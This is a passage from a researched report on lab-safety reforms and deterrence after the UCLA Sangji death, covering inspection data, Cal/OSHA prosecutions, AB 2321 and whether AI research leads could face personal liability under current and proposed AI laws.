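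In July, the new campus safety committee published its first review. By then the safety office was already re-inspecting critical violations within 48 hours instead of the usual 30 days, according to Lab Manager's *Campus Lab Safety Committee Presents Recommendations*. Laboratories also had to assess their hazards in writing and train people to use the right protective equipment. When Schonhaut (2009), in *Lab safety protocol is evaluated*, asked laboratory directors about the committee's 91-page report, several had not read it.

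| Change | In place at UCLA | What the 2012 agreement added |
|---|---|---|
| Flame-resistant coats | Bought by May 2009 | A binding duty to wear them in UCLA's chemistry laboratories |
| Written procedures | Updated by May 2009 | A signed procedure for each listed chemical, in every chemistry department in the system |
| Faster follow-up | By July 2009 | Unannounced inspections by Cal/OSHA |
| Mandatory safety training | By 2010 | Training before a new principal investigator could run a chemistry laboratory on any campus |
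| Closing a laboratory for repeated violations | By April 2013 | A duty on UCLA's safety office to halt imminently dangerous work |

Not everyone complied with the early reforms. In August 2009, according to Merlic's timeline, Cal/OSHA received a complaint about lab coats at UCLA. The following February it fined the university another $67,720, more than twice the original penalty, for what the Daily Bruin (2010) described as alleged violations since the death. Kevin Reed told reporters that many of the citations concerned old problems and that UCLA would "vigorously fight" them, as LAist reported. The university's lawyers were disputing a fine for missing lab coats while its safety office was pressing professors about them. That autumn, the office began unannounced checks of protective equipment. The timing suggests that the civil penalty against UCLA may have prompted the checks, though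 no source says so directly.

UCLA also spent money on the office. Gibson and colleagues write that the university exempted it from a hiring freeze during the recession and replaced departing inspectors with people who had research backgrounds, including several with doctorates. By 2013 the staff had grown from 55 to the equivalent of 67 full-time employees. In July 2010 the chancellor created the post of an associate vice chancellor who dealt with faculty about laboratory safety.

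The power to close a laboratory is the hardest change to date, because Gibson believed that inspectors already had it before the fire. By April 2013 there was a formal "three strike" policy for professors who failed to correct violations:

1. After one strike, the principal investigator received a special notice.
2. After two, he or she had to explain the failure in writing and appear before the campus safety committee with a plan.
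3. After three, the vice chancellor for research could close the laboratory for five days, and it could reopen only once the professor had taken corrective action.

Reports of uncorrected problems also went to more senior officials over time. The chair and the department's safety committee received the first report, the dean was included after 30 days, and the associate vice chancellor after 60. This gave the office the intermediate steps it had lacked in 2008. Inspectors could act on immediate dangers without waiting for strikes. For example, Gibson and colleagues write that a person handling a hazardous substance without suitable protective equipment had to correct the problem on the spot or stop work.

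The three-strike policy may have followed the charges, and if so, the prosecution may have helped the safety office get it. But the vice chancellor, not the office, decided whether to close a laboratory, and neither Merlic nor Gibson and colleagues mention any such closure.

Beyond UCLA, the timing suggests more strongly that the prosecution caused the change. According to Young and Smith, safety managers submitted draft policies on training and protective equipment for all research laboratories in the system in June 2012, six months after the charges and a month before the agreement. Young and Smith also noted that state rules already covered most of what the agreement required. The agreement mainly added stricter approval and documentation of written procedures and more reporting of serious injuries. Other campuses had been subject to the state rules for two decades, but in 2012 they suddenly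 had to prove that they were following them. They had to do so because the Regents were the employer and the defendant, which is evidence that institutional liability drove the change more than individual liability did.

### Inspections and compliance at UCLA

By UCLA's own figures, its safety office carried out more than four times as many laboratory inspections in 2012 as in 2007, and 2009 was the first year it met its goal of inspecting every laboratory annually. UCLA also recorded 21,789 safety class completions in 2012, up from 3,327 in 2007, counting a person once for each class. From 2001 to 2006, the annual total had never reached 500.

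The unannounced checks are better evidence of how professors and their staff behaved than the ordinary scheduled inspections in the last row of the table, because nobody could tidy up beforehand. Merlic reports the results of the unannounced checks, as do Gibson and colleagues.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced checks | 255 (autumn only) | 221 | 898 |
| Checks with no violation | 71% | 76% | 94% |
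| Lab coat violations per 100 checks | 7 | 1 | Under 1 |
| Laboratories with serious findings that needed a 48-hour re-inspection | 38% | 29% | 27% |

Lab coat violations, the problem most closely connected to Sangji's death, fell by about six-sevenths between 2010 and 2011. Most of the fall in serious findings came in the same period. Prosecutors did not file charges until the last week of 2011, so these improvements came while Harran's personal liability was still only a possibility.

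Overall compliance, by contrast, rose by only five points from 2010 to 2011, and then by 18 points in 2012, the year after the charges. This is the best statistical evidence that the prosecution made a difference, but it is not very strong. The office made four times as many checks in 2012 and visited some groups more than once, so people had more reason to expect an inspector. The Regents also signed their agreement in the middle of that year. Part of the gain came from fewer violations of UCLA's ban on food and drink in laboratories. These fell to about a quarter of their earlier rate, but they have little to do with fires.

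There are no comparable figures from before the fire. Researchers had been working under new rules for almost two years when the checks began, so the table probably omits the largest improvement. The closest baseline is Wheatley's estimate that about a fifth of the people he saw in laboratories lacked coats, but he was counting people, not violations per visit.

By comparison, fewer than 5% of UCLA's radiation laboratories needed a 48-hour re-inspection in the same three years. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a long-established safety culture under close federal regulation. The hazards are different, but radiation safety staff had evidently obtained good compliance from professors through years of routine control, without a criminal case.

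The agreement led some groups to throw out chemicals they no longer needed, an effect that the compliance rates do not capture. Together, state rules and the agreement required UCLA's chemists to keep a written procedure for each of roughly 1,000 listed chemicals that they used, and discarding chemicals was easier than writing the procedures. Gibson and colleagues call this an unintended consequence, though it may have improved safety more than some of the paperwork did.

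### What inspectors found on other campuses

*Continuing to Promote Careful Chemistry in the Post-Settlement Era* (Wong and Palmer, 2017) reports that the agreement cost the university's central office $24 million. This covered consultants to write procedures, protective equipment for all laboratory workers in the system, workers' compensation and legal fees, but not the campuses' own spending. Cal/OSHA inspected three campuses a year from 2014 to 2016, and safety staff held mock inspections at eight campuses to prepare.

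They still found people without lab coats, safety glasses or gloves. Written procedures were among the main things the Regents had promised, but some were incomplete, lacked the principal investigator's signature or set no limit on scaling up. Others simply copied the supplier's safety data sheets. In at least one laboratory, somebody had jammed a pipette tip into the mute button of a fume hood alarm.

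Wong and Palmer do not say how many laboratories had each problem, so their list cannot be compared with UCLA's percentages. Mock inspections are also meant to find faults. But they report that principal investigators generally knew about the safety program and left a laboratory manager or graduate student to run it, much as Harran had left training to Hurley. A professor can sign forms accepting responsibility without changing how the laboratory works.

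The prospect of an outside inspection got some professors' attention. One of Merlic's colleagues, who had passed the safety office's inspections, asked when Cal/OSHA would come, because his group was more likely to make a mess again the longer it had to wait. Merlic replied that the visits were supposed to be a surprise.

### How safety staff use the threat of law

Detailed field studies of how inspectors deal with scientists who outrank them help explain why legal responsibility alone often fails to change professors' behavior. None of these studies measured the effect of Harran's case, and most of their evidence predates the charges.

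*Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) has the largest set of records. It analyzes 5,057 violations in 236 laboratories at one eastern university from 2006 to 2010, and draws on 105 interviews with the university's safety staff. Laboratories with more research money had more violations. When the researchers followed the same laboratories from year to year, those whose funding was in the university's top 5% had about five or six more violations than those below the median, where the overall average was between six and seven. Tenured professors also had more violations, but this difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for funding, so money was probably the more important factor. Better-funded laboratories may also have more equipment and chemicals to inspect. The researchers controlled for publications, and in some analyses for the number of people, but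 could not fully rule out this explanation.

The interviews suggest that status was part of the problem. Some professors denied that the rules mattered, some disputed the findings, and others left students to make the repairs unsupervised. One had received the same findings for several years and told his department's safety committee, "I didn't think they were important." When an inspector e-mailed a professor about problems in the professor's laboratory, it "really hit the fan" because the inspector was not on the faculty. Harran similarly doubted Wheatley's finding but did not say so.

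The threat of closing a laboratory did work. If a laboratory kept failing inspections, the university warned in a third letter that it would close the laboratory until the problems were fixed, and would have to tell any federal agencies that funded the research. According to Basbug and colleagues, this letter always got a positive response. Yet they searched the records and found that the university had never closed a laboratory over safety violations. Professors believed the threat anyway, perhaps because the university had closed laboratories for financial misconduct and fraud. Closing a laboratory is a much milder punishment than prison, but the university can do it within weeks and without anyone having been hurt.

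Telling professors they were legally responsible did much less to make laboratories safer. At Eastern, the university's lawyer kept insisting that principal investigators had to accept responsibility, and the new system required each of them to sign a list of their duties. Huising and Silbey concluded that the system nevertheless shielded faculty from consequences. Safety improved because support staff worked around the professors, watching for problems and dealing with them. The professors fairly complained that they were responsible for problems, such as broken fume hoods, that only the university's slow facilities department could repair.

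*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011), an earlier article from the same university, describes how safety coordinators got to know the people in each department, asked questions widely and worked out practical compromises that kept laboratories close to the rules. Outside pressure, enough unscheduled time and managers who did not direct every step made this possible. In an example from Basbug and colleagues, a department head kept skipping his compulsory online training, so a coordinator made an appointment and sat with him for two hours to go through it. He finished the course and suggested better ways to handle biological waste.

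Scientists also judge rules by what they protect. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) draws on 17 months of observation in a bioscience laboratory, where researchers followed safety rules strictly when breaking them would also have threatened their experiments and their colleagues' trust. When a rule protected only bodies and the environment, they decided case by case whether to follow it. UCLA's figures are consistent with this. Of all protective equipment, gloves had the best compliance, and they can keep skin bacteria out of an experiment as well as chemicals off the hands. A lab coat does less to protect the experiment, so an inspector has to rely more on authority to get people to wear one.

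The idea that Harran's prosecution frightened professors into cooperating rests almost entirely on testimony. Huising and Silbey wrote that the charges swept through higher education like a "tsunami", but their fieldwork had ended four years earlier. Merlic's e-mails show that some professors worried about liability, while others were mostly annoyed by the forms. When a chemistry graduate student spoke to the Daily Bruin (2012) eight months after the charges, he had Sangji's death in mind. He said he often thought about the accident while working and imagined how horrible it had been for her and her family.

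### After the agreement expired

The agreement ended in July 2016, as did the certificates to the district attorney. Sangji's union had listed the agreement's limited term among its concerns in 2012, according to CWA's *UC Regents Strike Plea Deal in UCLA Lab Death*. In 2017, Wong and Palmer described some chemistry departments and safety offices as "worn out". People at one campus felt that the push for safety had gone too far. Campuses that had concentrated on chemistry still had to extend the safety work to other departments.

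Wong and Palmer also thought the gains were real. Free protective equipment, training and faculty-led safety committees had outlasted the agreement. Chemical safety officers on most campuses now had doctorates, which gave them more credibility with principal investigators. Wong and Palmer are university safety professionals assessing their own field, but their judgments match what the field studies found about status, since a professor who might dismiss an inspector's e-mail finds it harder to dismiss a fellow chemist.

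UCLA put the safety office's authority in writing in November 2020, when it adopted a new version of Policy 811 (UCLA, 2020). Under this version, the office can enforce "necessary sanctions", and its head can stop any activity that poses an imminent danger to life or health, including one run by faculty. The previous version dated from September 2007, so UCLA did not revise its main safety policy for almost 12 years after the fire.

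## Did the prosecution deter unsafe practice and make laboratories safer?

Benderly reports that a few days before the December 2011 deadline for filing charges, Sangji's sister Naveen wrote to the district attorney that prosecuting Harran and the university would be the "single most effective deterrent to unsafe laboratory conditions" at UCLA and elsewhere. Kevin Reed, the UCLA vice chancellor who called the death a tragedy but not a crime, told the Daily Bruin that the charges shifted attention away from improving safety.

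Inspection results and injury figures at UCLA both improved after the charges, so Reed's worry seems to have been misplaced there. The improvement does not prove Naveen Sangji right, however, because a lot else changed at UCLA at the same time. Outside UCLA, hardly anyone collected the figures needed to test her claim, and the few that exist are not encouraging.

### Injuries at UCLA

*Analyzing academic laboratory accidents to prevent accidents* (Merlic, 2018) presented UCLA's injury records for 2008 to 2016. The campus had about 110 laboratory accidents a year, 8% of all its accidents, and the number had fallen continuously since 2011. In the chemistry department, which had about 600 employees, incidents rose in 2010 and 2011 and began to fall in 2012.

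The timing fits the family's claim, since prosecutors filed the charges in the last week of 2011. But UCLA had started requiring people to report every laboratory accident, so some of the earlier rise may have come from injuries that would previously have gone unreported. The department also had no more than about 14 incidents in any year, so a few injuries could change the trend. The Regents' agreement and far more frequent unannounced checks also came in 2012, so the charges were not the only possible cause.

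Merlic attributes the improvement to UCLA's reforms as a whole. He lists the legal filings among the things that prompted those reforms, along with the accident, Cal/OSHA's inspections and the federal laboratory standard. His figures can't show how much the prosecution contributed.

Injuries also fell in a part of UCLA that had little connection with the case. The division that cares for laboratory animals accounted for 30% of the campus's laboratory incidents, mostly falls, animal bites and strains from lifting. Incidents there dropped significantly after 2010. Merlic attributes this to monthly safety meetings, extra money and a two-hour practical class in handling and restraining animals. Harran's prosecution seems unlikely to have contributed much.

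Most of the injuries in these records were also minor. Cuts and punctures were the largest group, and a fall in their number is weak evidence about the risk of another fatal fire. Merlic described a recent accident in which a failed hotplate overheated an oil bath and a pressure vessel exploded, seriously injuring a student. It was the third injury in recent years at the University of California to a student trying to fix an experiment that was running out of control. He concluded that laboratories had to train people for emergencies, which nobody had done in Harran's group.

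### Habits at other universities

When the charges were filed, there was little evidence that scientists outside UCLA had changed how they worked, according to Physics Today's *Criminal charges brought after researcher dies* (2011), which summarized a report in *Nature*. Several surveys were done later, but there are no earlier ones to compare them to. A good test of deterrence would have surveyed the same laboratories before and after the charges.

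The most useful study, by Schröder and colleagues, compared researchers in universities, government and industry. Ménard and Trant (2020) report its main results in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, and *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* gives the sample sizes.

| What researchers said they did | Universities (991 people) | Government (133) | Industry (120) |
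|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |
| Assessed the risks before an experiment | 18% | 36% | 43% |

Schröder and colleagues reported in 2016 that about a quarter of researchers had no training in the specific hazard they worked with. Only 26% of university researchers said they had received safety training within 30 days of starting experiments. Prosecutors had alleged both failures, among others, in Harran's laboratory, and they were evidently still common elsewhere.

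The true figures may be worse, because people tend to overstate how careful they are, and Ménard and Trant found no study that had directly observed what researchers wore. Feeling safe is also a poor measure of actual safety. In survey results quoted by Kansas State University, 90% of academic respondents felt safe in the laboratory, although 45% had been injured there and 30% had seen somebody suffer a major injury.

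More than ten years after Sangji's death, Ménard and Trant found no evidence of "sweeping, fundamental changes" in how academic chemistry approached safety. They also knew of no principal investigator who had lost a job or a grant because of a poor safety record. None of this rules out an effect, since habits might have been worse without the prosecution.

Some evidence suggests that pressure on professors could reduce injuries. In a survey of 406 students and postdoctoral researchers that Merlic cites, those whose principal investigator monitored safety reported fewer injuries. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* also reports that academic researchers wore protective equipment more reliably when a principal investigator or safety officer was checking. Both findings are correlations, and careful professors may run safer laboratories for other reasons. If the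 monitoring caused these differences, a prosecution would help to the extent that it got professors to watch work at the bench rather than just sign more forms.

### Are university laboratories 11 times as dangerous?

People who want tougher enforcement often say that researchers are 11 times as likely to get hurt in a university laboratory as in an industrial one. The figure comes from a letter that three chemical company executives, led by William Banholzer of Dow, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2013. Benderly's article on the Sangji case wrongly attributes the figure to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

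Bruce Backus, who ran the safety office at Washington University in St. Louis, asked Banholzer how he had calculated the figure. Backus (2016) explains in *Source of the OSHA statement* that Banholzer had divided the injury rate for the whole college and university sector by the rate for one company, Dow. The university rate included accidents to groundskeepers and kitchen staff. Backus pointed out that, by the same method, the laboratories of DuPont and Corning would appear three to five times as dangerous as an "industrial lab", though executives from those companies had also signed the letter.

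The number had also grown, as Chemjobber (2013) noticed that Banholzer had earlier put the ratio at seven to one. A 1995 safety handbook made a similar claim, that academic laboratories had 10 to 50 times as many accidents. That figure probably came from James Kaufman of the Laboratory Safety Institute, who told Backus that his estimates went back to surveys of a few chemistry departments in the 1980s.

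*Chemical & Engineering News* stated in a note added to the letter in August 2016 that the statistic was inaccurate and that no national injury rates existed for research laboratories. Chemjobber (2016) reproduces the note in *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates*.

Broader comparisons show a difference much smaller than elevenfold. In a message preserved in *Source of the OSHA statement* (Wood-Black, 2016), Edward Chainani, a safety engineer at the University of Illinois, gave federal figures for 2014. Chemical manufacturers had 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, while private and state-run education each had 2.1, although the education categories included schools. Merlic's figures for California are also close, at 2.9% for colleges and 2.8% for chemical manufacturing. *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference* (Ashbrook, 2015) found that only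 4 of the 18 American laboratory deaths listed on a memorial page over ten years happened at universities.

The evidence does not support the figure of 11, but nobody has shown that university laboratories are as safe as industrial ones. Most official rates leave out students who are not on the payroll, as Banholzer told Backus, and students do much of the work in academic laboratories. Ashbrook's count of deaths does not adjust for the number of people working in each kind of laboratory. The survey results on lab coats and risk assessment are better evidence that universities are less safe. Because of the same lack of data, nobody can say whether accidents in American university laboratories became more or less common after 2011.

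### Serious accidents since the charges

The best national list of laboratory accidents comes from the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. According to Ménard and Trant, the board recorded 120 accidents in academic research laboratories from 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths. Undark's *Warning* (2016) notes that the board's information suggested at least one significant incident a month, but that this did not lead to more careful counting. The list covers only the accidents the board heard about, so it cannot show a trend.

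In March 2016, the University of Hawaii had one of the worst laboratory accidents since the charges. Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher, lost an arm when a tank of mixed hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded. The University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, created after Sangji's death, investigated and warned that people who become familiar with a hazard can slip "from cautiousness to complacency". Hawaii's workplace safety agency fined the University of Hawaii $115,500, more than three times UCLA's first fine, but nobody faced criminal charges.

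A single accident can't show that deterrence failed, especially one in another state. California's section 6425 did not apply in Hawaii, and the federal offense is much narrower. A professor there could have followed Harran's case closely and reasonably concluded that he or she faced little legal risk.

No other American academic is widely known to have been prosecuted over a laboratory death. One reason is that many victims have been students. Benderly explains that no government agency could impose penalties after the 2010 explosion at Texas Tech, or after a lathe strangled Michele Dufault, a Yale undergraduate, in 2011, because workplace safety law did not cover the victims.

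Harran was not the last academic to face a criminal case over a laboratory accident. On 26 December 2018, an explosion killed three students at Beijing Jiaotong University in China during research on treating wastewater. The official investigation blamed hydrogen from a mixture of magnesium powder and phosphoric acid. Its report, published in February 2019, stated that police had opened criminal cases against the professor in charge of the project and the laboratory's manager. The report appeared before any trial, so it does not show whether either was convicted.

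### How likely is a prosecution in California now?

A California professor faces more legal risk than one in Hawaii, but the risk is still small. Cal/OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of the Bureau of Investigations* shows that few workplace deaths lead to charges.

| Year | Cases opened | Closed without referral | Closed because there was no serious accident-related citation | Referred to prosecutors | Charged |
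|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 258 | 777 | 712 | 3 | 7 |
| 2023 | 265 | 159 | 157 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 282 | 205 | 170 | 8 | 1 |

Some of the charges relate to cases the Bureau referred in earlier years, and the last column also includes cases where prosecutors took civil action or secured another remedy.

In 2024 the Bureau referred about 4% of the cases it completed to prosecutors, but a case like Sangji's would have had a higher chance of referral. Of the 205 cases it closed without referral, the Bureau closed 170 administratively because Cal/OSHA's civil inspectors had not issued a serious citation linked to the accident. The inspectors did issue one to UCLA, over Sangji's clothing, so her case would not have been closed for that reason. Of the 43 remaining cases in 2024, the Bureau closed 35 after a field investigation and referred eight. On those figures, a similar death today would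 have roughly a one in five chance of reaching a prosecutor, who could still decline the case.

None of the eight referrals involved a university. Most concerned construction and other heavy work, and two concerned farms where a former employee had shot workers. The year's only conviction was of Warren Lee, who owned a warehouse business where a worker fell about 13 feet from a raised forklift in December 2018. In February 2024, Lee pleaded no contest to a misdemeanor under section 6425(a), the law used against Harran. He received six months' probation and had to pay fines and restitution. Harran's conditions lasted much longer than Lee's probation, but Harran was not convicted.

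The Bureau's earlier record was weaker. California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) found that the Bureau referred 31 cases from 2019 to 2022 and closed 1,800 without referral. For much of that time, the Bureau had three field investigators for the whole state. In one case the auditor examined, a fuel tank exploded and killed a worker because the employer had not tested it for leftover gas. Cal/OSHA had cited the employer for a willful violation that caused the accident, and the citation survived an appeal. The Bureau still closed the case, recording only "insufficient evidence". It had no written policy on how to explain such decisions.

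Prosecution was even less likely when the injured worker survived. The auditor examined four serious non-fatal accidents that the Bureau should have reviewed, including one in which two workers lost limbs, and found no sign that the Bureau had seen any of the files. At an August 2025 hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2025), the chair described a construction worker who was paralyzed from the chest down by a falling pipe. The Bureau never investigated, although section 6425 already covered permanent injuries.

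Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who had requested the audit, responded by introducing AB 2321. Her first version would have made local prosecutors responsible for investigating deaths and permanent total disabilities, provided the state funded the work. According to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2321* (2026), she aimed to deter future crimes, while the California Chamber of Commerce objected that prosecutors "are not workplace safety experts". The objection has some force, since prosecutors in Harran's case depended heavily on Baudendistel, a specialist investigator. By May, lawmakers had reduced the plan to a five-year trial in two counties, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2321* (2026).

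The bill became law on 30 September 2026 without that transfer. CalMatters' *AB 2321* (2026) summarizes the final version, which makes several changes:

- **A wider crime:** A willful violation is now an offense under section 6425 if it causes any serious injury, illness or exposure, and not only death or lasting harm.
- **Earlier notice:** Cal/OSHA must immediately tell the Bureau and the local prosecutor about serious accidents.
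- **More investigations:** The Bureau must investigate a serious injury, illness or exposure whenever Cal/OSHA issues a citation for a willful violation.
- **Written rules:** The Bureau must set out how it decides which cases to investigate and refer.
- **Obstruction:** Willfully interfering with Cal/OSHA's investigators becomes a misdemeanor.

As an ordinary statute, the law should take effect on 1 January 2027. It could matter more to laboratories than to many other workplaces, because deaths there are rare while burns and chemical exposures are not. A professor whose research assistant spent a week in hospital and recovered fully faced little risk of charges under the old law, but could face them under the new one if the assistant was an employee and the violation was willful. How often this happens will depend largely on the Bureau's staffing. The Bureau filled 11 positions in 2024, mostly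 investigators, but started 2025 with 336 investigations still open.

### Would people hide their mistakes?

Critics argue that criminal charges make people conceal accidents, so nobody learns from them. Scientific American's *Safety in academic chemistry labs (with some thoughts on incentives)* raises this concern about penalties in general. In an e-mail exchange among safety professionals (Neal 2015, in *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference*), James Keating wrote that accident data would be "totally worthless" unless the people reporting stayed anonymous. Another participant called for a "just culture", which would keep the concern for safety without the habit of blame.

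In the studies that Ménard and Trant reviewed, between 25% and 38% of laboratory staff had had an accident or injury that they did not report to their supervisor. Ménard and Trant think that investigations that feel like punishment make underreporting worse. But fear of prison is unlikely to explain most of it, because prosecutions were almost unknown and the people hiding the accidents were often the ones who had been hurt.

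Aviation provides better evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could be punished for errors they reported, and they submitted about 15 reports a year. Denmark then passed a law that protected them from punishment and kept their names confidential. They submitted more than 900 reports in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the aviation safety group Global Aviation Information Network. More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, but they can help a safety office find and fix problems.

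But the Danish protection had limits, and so does a similar American scheme. Since the 1970s, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives any penalty, except for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. So even aviation, which critics of blame often hold up as a model, would not have protected a supervisor who willfully broke the rules and caused a death.

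Supporters of prosecution can make the same distinction between honest mistakes and willful violations. Section 6425 applies to willful violations, and a chemist whose hand slips, or a professor who misjudges a new reaction, has not committed one. In principle, a university could promise that nobody will be punished for reporting an honest mistake and still leave willful violations to prosecutors.

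Mistakes are harder to separate from culpable conduct in practice, because people must decide whether to report before they know how a prosecutor will see the matter. Harran's case was unclear, since his reliance on Hurley looked more like a mistake than his alleged silence about missing coats did. A professor in that position might well hesitate before writing anything down.

Under the old law, concealment did little to help someone avoid prosecution, because nobody can hide a death. AB 2321 gives supervisors a stronger reason to play down burns and chemical exposures, which are easier to hide. The penalty for obstructing investigators will help only if they hear about the accident. Universities could reduce the problem with a confidential system for reporting near misses, though they would have to make clear that it offered no protection from a criminal investigation.

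Critics also complain that legal pressure produces paperwork, as the Regents' agreement certainly did.

### Inspections and publicity

Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the likelihood of getting caught generally deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Harran's prosecution was severe but very unlikely to happen to anyone else, while inspections carry small penalties that many more employers can expect to face.

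Unusually good evidence that inspections reduce injuries comes from Cal/OSHA, which chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Because the choice was random, the inspections probably caused the difference. The study did not cover universities, where professors have more independence than most managers.

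Publicity may have an even stronger effect. From 2009, federal OSHA issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a certain amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared what happened after fines just above and just below that amount. A press release led other nearby workplaces in the same industry to break fewer rules and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

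This could be the best argument for the family's view. UCLA's fine alone would probably have been in the news for a few weeks, but the felony case kept Sangji's death in the news until 2018. Some of the prosecution's effect on other professors may have come from publicity rather than a realistic fear of prison. However, the employers in Johnson's study were close enough to expect a visit from the same inspectors, while most American professors were outside California and could not expect one from Baudendistel.

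Neither study tested what happens when prosecutors charge an individual supervisor, and such cases are too rare to study in the same way. Prosecution might deter supervisors in a way that inspections and press releases don't, since an employer can pay a fine without the person responsible noticing. But prosecution is slow. Harran's case took almost ten years from the fire to the dismissal, and Lee's took more than five from the death to the plea.

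California has meanwhile neglected inspections, the method with the strongest evidence behind it. In the year to June 2024, almost a third of Cal/OSHA's positions were vacant, and it handled more than 80% of valid complaints by sending the employer a letter. The State Auditor found that Cal/OSHA had done only 16 follow-up inspections in five years to check that employers had corrected violations. The largest fund that pays for Cal/OSHA's work had about $201 million left over.

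## Could AI research leads be held personally liable in the same way?

Section 6425, the California law that prosecutors used against Harran, applies to all workplaces, including AI companies. An AI research lead directs a team that trains, modifies or tests AI models, and decides how to run its experiments. If a lead willfully ignored a safety standard and a robot under test crushed a technician, prosecutors could bring much the same case. But many of the dangers that worry AI regulators, such as cyberattacks, mainly threaten people outside the company. The AI laws that deal with those dangers penalize companies, not the people who run their research.

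### The AI laws in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarizes as incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act is similar, while the European Union's AI Act has its own rules for powerful general-purpose models.

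| Law | Status | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
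| AI Act (EU), most powerful general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

All of these fines fall on the developer, and none of the three laws treats an employee who directs a company's research as the developer. In theory a developer could be one person, but that person would need more than $500 million in revenue to face SB 53's fines. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

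The EU's law also exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is when a research lead's decisions matter most. But the European Commission expects developers of the most powerful models to start assessing risks during development.

SB 53 was once stricter. To satisfy opponents, lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, among other changes, according to a legislative analysis for the California State Assembly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they also gave up liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

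### Bills that would punish individuals

The clearest attempt to make individuals liable is a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who break or try to get around the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the summary in Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced closure and dissolution.

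*Gizmodo* interpreted the bill's prison terms as applying to the individuals in charge, but the summary refers more broadly to any "persons", which could include ordinary engineers. *Gizmodo* also thought the bill had very little chance of passing under the current administration.

Unlike section 6425, this bill would make it a crime to build a forbidden system or ignore the pause even if nobody got hurt. A lead who skipped a safety test on a permitted system would not obviously have committed that crime. But the ban would cover any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the best current models already qualify.

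Other federal proposals put the penalties or duties on companies:

- A bipartisan House bill would fine developers $1 million per violation and subject them to licensed outside auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.
- A Senate bill from 2025 would charge $1 million a day for deploying a very large model without taking part in a federal testing program, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.
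- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

A draft bill by Sen. Marsha Blackburn contains criminal prohibitions, but they are in a part that would also keep minors from using AI companions. Its sections on harm from advanced AI cover the liability of developers and of the businesses that use their products. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

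California's proposed Assure Act would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development, as Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. This could matter for research leads because an outside auditor could notice a skipped test. A second bill would limit how much computing power the five fastest-moving companies could use for self-improving AI and require independent checks of their monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

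### Criminal investigations and the Hugging Face break-in

Prosecutors have begun to look at AI companies, though mostly over what chatbots tell their users. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. In June, he sued the company over two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the two people to seek help (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

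French prosecutors investigating the social network X and its chatbot, Grok, searched the company's Paris offices in February 2026. They summoned Elon Musk and the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino for questioning as managers of the platform. Like Harran's prosecutors, they were investigating individuals because of the positions those people held. But the French case is about content on a public platform and has little to do with how anyone ran an experiment.

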